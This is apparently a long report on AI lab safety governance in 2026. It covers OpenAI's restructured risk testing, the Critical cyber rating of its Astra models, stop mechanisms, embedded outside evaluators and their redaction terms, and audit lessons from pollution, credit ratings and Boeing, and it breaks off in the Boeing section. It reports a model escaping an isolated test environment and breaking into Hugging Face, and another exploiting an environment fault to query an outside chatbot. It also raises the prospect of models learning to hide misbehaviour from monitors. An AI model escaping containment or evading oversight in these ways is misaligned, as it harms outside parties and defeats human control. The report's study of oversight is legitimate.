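In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web, the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

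OpenAI disputed this on 18 August, when a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and that all three reported to Jain, whom OpenAI now described as "our head of safety". The Next Web added the statement to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

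Both accounts describe senior people who each handle one subject, and they differ mainly on whether those people still form a team. Their independence depends more on what else they do. If they work only on safety and Jain manages them, OpenAI may have done little more than remove a layer of management. If they also have to deliver new abilities, the same people are testing and building. The Next Web's article places them "inside the teams shipping the product", but OpenAI's statement that they all report to the head of safety suggests otherwise.

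The shared reporting line higher up remains under either account. If the July memo still applied in August, Jain reported to the vice president responsible for both research and safety. The spokesperson didn't address this in the statement.

Dividing the work by subject has another drawback, because risks can combine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity leader might judge the hacking ability manageable, and a self-improvement leader might think the same of the autonomy, so somebody has to look at both results together. Under OpenAI's account, that would presumably be Jain, who would do it alongside the rest of her job.

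### What the August slowdown shows

About a week after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, OpenAI found after a few days of tests that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, one of its most inconvenient safety findings so far. It announced this the next day, 7 August. It also paused some of its work on Astra and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

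OpenAI's framework probably left less room for discretion than the announcement might suggest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own rules required the slowdown. Once a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. As of early August, OpenAI hadn't formally given Astra that rating, which may explain why it stopped only some of the work.

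The case exposed a weakness in the rule. The 2025 framework lists security practices for models at the High level but none for the Critical level, so OpenAI had to write the requirements for restarting work when it already had a model that needed to meet them. Stricter requirements meant a longer delay, which gave the people setting them a conflict of interest much like that of someone who sets a cut-off after seeing the score.

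OpenAI also slowed other work, partly because one of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and the Astra results. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

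OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored model runs. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen cheaper measures.

The slowdown is therefore good evidence that, after placing safety under a research executive, OpenAI could still produce an unwelcome result and act on it within days. It is weaker evidence that the new structure works well.

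Outsiders don't know who made the decision. OpenAI doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or name the people who judged the results in either August announcement. The testers may have raised the alarm and their managers agreed at once, or the managers may have been more cautious than the testers. The lesson for other companies would be different in each case.

The timing also makes the new structure hard to judge. OpenAI had merged the teams only four weeks earlier, and people who had worked under the old arrangement had presumably built many of the tests. If sharing a manager gradually leads testers to try less hard, the effect would take months to appear. Caution was also unusually easy to defend in August, because OpenAI had just had to explain how its model got into another company's systems, and members of Congress were demanding answers about rogue agents.

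The strength of the result probably mattered too. Astra went on to break into a real browser, so its result was not borderline. Testers need the most protection when a score is close enough to the cut-off that a colleague could argue in good faith that it should count as a pass.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so underestimating the model left it with less supervision. An underestimate can therefore do harm long before anyone runs a formal test for release.

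### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI announced a broader change on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk of going ahead. Regulators and companies already use safety cases for nuclear power and aviation.

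At an ordinary capability gate, a model often passes because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, so a weak test favours release. A safety case requires the company to show that going ahead is acceptable, and a weak test undermines that argument. For example, a reviewer who reads that the model had only one attempt at each task can reject the claim that it lacks the ability being tested.

Safety cases don't remove the conflict of interest. The staff who want to continue training may well write the case, and they will look for evidence that supports it, so somebody else has to look for what they left out. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict. In September it was still working on a framework to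 make the practice official.

OpenAI added more detail on 18 November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The board's safety committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the Safety Advisory Group may also check them, though it is unclear how often it will.

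OpenAI now tests a model before staff use it, checking whether it behaves as intended and whether people can effectively monitor it. This review is important because staff use takes the model out of its isolated environment and lets it reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended assessing these risks before wide internal use instead of afterwards.

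The November rules also give staff another way to object, by letting any employee propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about whether to disclose it, the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision instead of only advising. But if leadership still appoints the group's members, that weakness remains.

OpenAI has also taken some of the power to stop a model away from individual researchers. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in its environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule covered this alert, staff greatly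 exceeded the limit.

A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to give the order. It works whether or not the researchers built a way to stop the model into their own programs, so a researcher who forgets to, or would rather finish the experiment, can't prevent a halt.

None of this seems to have replaced the *Preparedness Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks, and published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to accompany it. In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the older document, which Constantin says dates mostly from 2023. OpenAI still used it on 1 September to rate Astra as Critical. The same advisory group and board committee appear in the November rules, and there was no sign of a new version by early December.

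OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before an update appeared. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, outsiders have to piece together the current rules from the 2025 framework and a series of announcements, which makes it harder to tell whether the company has broken them.

### The case for and against embedding testers

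Suppose a model's hacking score jumps halfway through training. A tester who works among the researchers might see it that afternoon, find out which change caused it and ask the researchers to stop before the next stage. A separate team might not see the model until it was finished and had a launch date. The Next Web gives another reason to embed testers: a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

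The model that broke into Hugging Face partly supports this view. OpenAI had never planned to release it, so tests shortly before a release might not have caught the danger. The *Preparedness Framework* can cover a model during development, but only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. A tester who saw the model at work every day might have noticed that the forecast was wrong. But the chief scientist's explanation was that the company had underestimated the model, and few people are closer to the research than he is, so familiarity with a model doesn't guarantee a good estimate of what it can do.

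Suppose the score is 61, the limit is 60 and the launch is ten days away. A researcher suggests that the harness counted one task twice. He may be right, but the tester is on his team and will have to keep working with him whatever she decides. If they can't agree, the question goes to a manager responsible for both the test and the launch. A tester on a separate team can take the dispute to someone whose job is to defend the measurement.

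A separate team is also easier to hold to account. If it clears a dangerous model, regulators, journalists and colleagues know whom to question. OpenAI hasn't publicly named the leaders responsible for each subject, which makes this harder. But executives can dissolve a separate team whenever they choose. The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. If OpenAI's denial is correct, the count is two, which still suggests that separation gives a team little protection.

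The arguments for embedding mostly concern where testers work and what they can see, not who manages them, which is the main concern of the arguments for separation. A company could therefore place testers among its researchers and have someone outside research set their pay, hear their objections and pass unresolved disputes to the board. OpenAI describes subject leaders who report to a head of safety, which comes fairly close to this but falls short if she reports to the executive in charge of research. OpenAI began to admit outside assessors in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and they might make up for some of that weakness.

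In its August article on the Preparedness team, The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI did report the pause that followed the September incident, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. That counts in its favour, although a model reaching the internet caused the pause, not a disputed test score. A harder case would be a score just over a cut-off, with a launch approaching and no recent incident to make caution the obvious choice. Outsiders could judge how OpenAI handled that case only if it disclosed who ran the test, what the advisory group recommended and whether leadership followed the advice.

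## What outside evaluators add and where their independence stops

By December 2026, a few outside evaluators could work inside AI companies rather than rely on what the companies chose to publish about their tests. METR had a team of six at Anthropic, and staff from four organisations had started, or were about to start, similar work at OpenAI. Their value depends on what they do there, what the company shows them and how much of it they can report.

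### What three kinds of outside work can catch

An outside evaluator can run its own tests, rerun the company's tests, or audit the company's reasoning. In the invented hacking test, a model solved 17 of 40 tasks, below the cut-off of 20. An evaluator with its own tasks and harness might find that the model does far better with a day per task, or that the 40 programs were unusually hard to break into.

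An outside evaluator who reruns the same tasks in the company's harness can catch selective reporting, or a test on a weaker version of the model than the one the company plans to release. But if the harness limits the model to an hour per task, the rerun won't show that an hour was too short.

An auditor can review the company's reasoning without running any tests. She asks why the cut-off is 20, why the company counted refusals as failures, and whether a score of 17 supports the claim that the model is safe. She can catch flaws in what the company concludes from the score, but she will probably miss errors in the score itself.

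METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly audits of this kind. After reviewing the February 2026 report, METR published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers, who called their work "relatively lightweight", could find gaps in the company's argument but would have had little chance of noticing an incident that the report left out.

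Auditing makes most sense when outsiders can't repeat the work themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to let anyone download. OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to learn whether an attacker could bring it to the High level in biology or hacking the same way. Few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment to repeat that. OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its method and results, changed the retraining after their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their advice.

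An audit also needs a claim specific enough to be disproved. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could prove false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research has tried to address this at OpenAI by starting from four specific claims. One is that models haven't attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use, a claim that a single good counterexample would refute.

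Timing limits all three kinds of work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release, which is too late to catch a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face during development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which an outsider can't examine by sending questions to a model.

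METR reached a similar conclusion after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this and shared the incidents. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would want to know whether training had improved its behaviour or taught it to hide its misbehaviour. Evaluators can't tell which from pre-release tests unless they also have deep access to the company's internal systems.

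### An outside test that agreed with the lab

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't planted any way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models still took over the network without human help in every completed run, doing original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

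The institute concluded that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The support was useful because the earlier outside evidence, from Irregular, had been weaker than OpenAI's own. Now government staff with no stake in OpenAI's sales had obtained a similar result on a network that OpenAI didn't design.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Outside evaluators make errors too, though this one would have made the models look more dangerous. The network was also simulated, whereas OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many well-protected real systems.

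OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical three months earlier, so the institute was confirming a decision that had already cost the company money and delayed its work. An outsider is more useful when it disagrees with a company that wants to clear a model. METR came closer to that in November with its finding on Anthropic's early warning threshold, partly because it had read the private version of the company's risk report.

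### From approval to redaction

Until recently, companies could usually stop an outside evaluator from publishing. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. The terms also made the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the agreement itself confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

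METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still supported the arrangement as a way to try out methods without the friction of a formal relationship. Checking for confidential material explains the need for legal approval, but it does not clearly explain why communications staff also had to approve the post.

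In a pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under stricter terms, since Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

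This record is encouraging, but it can't show that the vetoes were harmless. If a company had blocked a report entirely, the contract would probably have barred the evaluator from telling anyone, and the public would have seen only the reports that got through. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also soften the wording of a report before the company reads it.

### The promises of September 2026

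In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "a great idea", according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) treats his statement as a vow by OpenAI to provide such access.

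About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Anthropic. One of the Accord's four commitments is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Koch regards the Accord as a plan for companies to police themselves.

The Accord calls for less than Altman had promised. A company could satisfy its wording by hiring one evaluator for a few weeks and showing it very little. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of meeting the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but falls short of the pledge. He is also glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up.

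### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would show the material to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

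Anthropic gave METR's team company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). A month later, OpenAI announced its programme, for which it chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the arrangements at OpenAI.

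| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Systems | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts |
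| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Not among the published terms |
| What the company can remove | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
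| What the evaluator can say about the limits | What it thinks of the redactions and whether they were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. The right is a small burden on OpenAI and valuable to readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a clean report on three models left out a fourth that OpenAI had refused to show Apollo.

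Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also get an unredacted copy of the findings, so at least a few people above management can see what OpenAI removed from the public version.

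The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that an alignment test had badly misjudged a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic, but in-depth. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can sample from different stages of the run, examine the monitoring records and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed that METR will test the company's monitoring.

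Goodfire, by contrast, will use its own software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but work done mainly for the developer can't do much to keep the developer honest.

OpenAI also adopted rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and the time before publication, when it can ask for delays. A cooling-off period usually stops people from moving straight between a company and the organisation that inspects it. That makes sense here, since an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to be agreeable. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. But if the report concerns a model that is about to launch, a month's delay may remove most of the report's value.

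### What Anthropic removed from METR's reports

METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of these arrangements. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

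The narrow categories that Anthropic announced in October don't seem to have governed this report. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from it, and described the same terms for its companion review of the August risk report. METR had started the work in August, so perhaps an earlier agreement still applied. A report under the October terms would better test whether Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories, although "model architecture" could cover a lot if Anthropic's lawyers read it broadly.

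Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because evidence about why a lab is progressing faster often shows how to do it. If METR had published that evidence, competitors could have copied the methods, which would hurt Anthropic's business and speed up the race that worries METR. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting evidence because it was embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. That judgment has to come from someone who has seen the evidence, so METR's right under the October terms to say whether a redaction is justified is one of the most useful in the agreement.

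Other researchers also can't check METR's work without the missing evidence. METR noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has much less to gain from a low number.

METR also restricts information within its own organisation, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Without these limits, companies would be unlikely to share their secrets, especially with an evaluator that also works for their competitors. But the limits also mean that fewer colleagues can spot a mistake before METR publishes.

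### Talking to the people who ran the test

The most important facts about a conflict of interest are often not written down. A test log, for example, may record the time limit but not why someone chose it.

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on its limits on assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. In her view, employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't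 on the approved list, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A company has good reasons to keep outsiders off its Slack, which contains customers' problems, personnel matters and gossip. But it could let evaluators search the channels where staff plan and discuss safety tests. Those channels would cover most of what an evaluator needs to learn about a disputed score, although the search would miss private messages.

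Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team stopped a test early because of a launch date. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

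OpenAI has a fair point, because the engineer may be wrong or may have heard the story secondhand. A formal statement from the company is also stronger evidence than a remark over lunch, and harder to take back. But the rule makes OpenAI a judge of testimony about its own conduct. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim about the timing of a test can't tell whether the claim reflected a scandal or a misunderstanding.

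### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's rules on staff contact followed a dispute over what employees may tell outsiders. Two days after Brockman signed the Accord, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly for sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident.

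OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Koch, it later repeated the charge without giving further evidence. The researchers dispute the charge and wrote that they don't believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

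Koch and two co-authors wrote the article to argue against self-regulation, and they describe themselves as people who have worked inside a frontier lab and help whistleblowers speak out. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator may share more than an internal procedure allows, particularly if the procedure is vague. Settling the question would require the procedures in force at the time and the messages the researchers sent, neither of which is public.

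Even without knowing who was right, an OpenAI engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate to tell an evaluator that a test was too short. The approved list could help here, because employees on it have the company's explicit permission to talk. But it gives everyone else more reason to stay quiet, and the person who set the test's time limit may not be on it.

The article also shows why access shouldn't be the only way to learn about a company's failures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, according to Koch, and kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Those investigators hadn't agreed to any redactions. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

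### Friends, funders and free tokens

Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent even when a company gives them everything they ask for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check and first points to friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would have to withdraw.

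Anthropic's rules on its reviewers' personal ties don't exclude friends, and a rule that did would be almost impossible to apply in a field this small. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Disclosure lets readers be more sceptical of a favourable finding. Not all of METR's findings on Anthropic have been favourable.

Money raises a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models. It says that payment never depends on the result and that some assessors decline it. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, no funding from AI companies, and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models.

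Gyges objects that tokens are the labs' main product and worth a lot of money. This objection is weak when the tokens are used to test the model itself, since a restaurant inspector doesn't pay for food samples either. But METR also uses the tokens for its other research and engineering, so it would lose something it relies on every day if it fell out with a lab. A stricter rule would make METR pay for the tokens it uses in that other work.

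The funding link that Gyges describes is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes there is no proof. The link matters less than it would if METR depended on that grant, because METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it could probably survive the loss of any one funder.

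Goodfire's commercial ties are closer. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders care about more than money. Still, OpenAI recently wanted to buy Goodfire and might want to again, which gives Goodfire an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

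Small staffs also limit the evaluators. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can examine a few questions thoroughly, but they can't watch a whole company, so they depend on its staff to tell them where to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or access, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the published terms obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a release because an evaluator objects.

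The companies can also end evaluators' access. Evaluators could test models after release without permission, and METR sometimes does. But only three of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had no developer involvement, and all three concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Everything METR knows about unreleased American models depends on their developers' consent.

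Expelling METR after a damaging report would bring Anthropic press coverage, which probably protects METR for now. OpenAI's pilots are easier to end quietly. Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks, and both sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. OpenAI could let that plan lapse without having to explain why. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Gyges points out that those examiners work for the government and that a bank can't opt out of their supervision.

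## What other industries have learned about who should measure

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who are one precedent among many. In most regulated industries, companies measure something about their own products or pay somebody else to do it. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from scandals, where it is hard to separate the effect of a conflict of interest from everything else that went wrong. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers tested a reform of pollution auditing in a randomised experiment.

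### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

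Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

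Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories still under the old system, where the auditors didn't know this might happen. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

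Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator kept the harshest ones, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for factories far over the limit, so those only slightly over it had less to fear from an honest report.

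The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because there were too few factories to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. A factory that chooses its own auditor will still prefer a lenient one, even if somebody rechecks the readings. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no rechecks can keep the money and invent the numbers. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that they helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. Auditors were already more truthful in the first year, when nobody had specified a penalty for a bad recheck.

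The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat still found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports.

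### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company issuing the debt usually pays for the rating and can go to another agency next time, so a strict agency risks losing customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

The crisis had many causes, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of payment. In one, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

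Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. A business-oriented team rated the securities, and a surveillance team monitored them. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so separating staff inside a company can evidently improve a measurement even if the company's income still depends on its customers. But the better judgement didn't protect investors who had relied on the original rating.

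Reformers mostly let issuers keep choosing their credit rating agency. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, so their fees depended less on giving a favorable rating, but an issuer could still choose a different agency for its next deal. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

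An AI developer can also choose its evaluators and decide whom to invite back, so refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. Analysts can eventually check credit ratings against thousands of defaults, but a wrong verdict on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe may never come to light, or may do so only once.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

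The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing had around 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and, from 2009, also selected and managed them. Before that, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with the agency.

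Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

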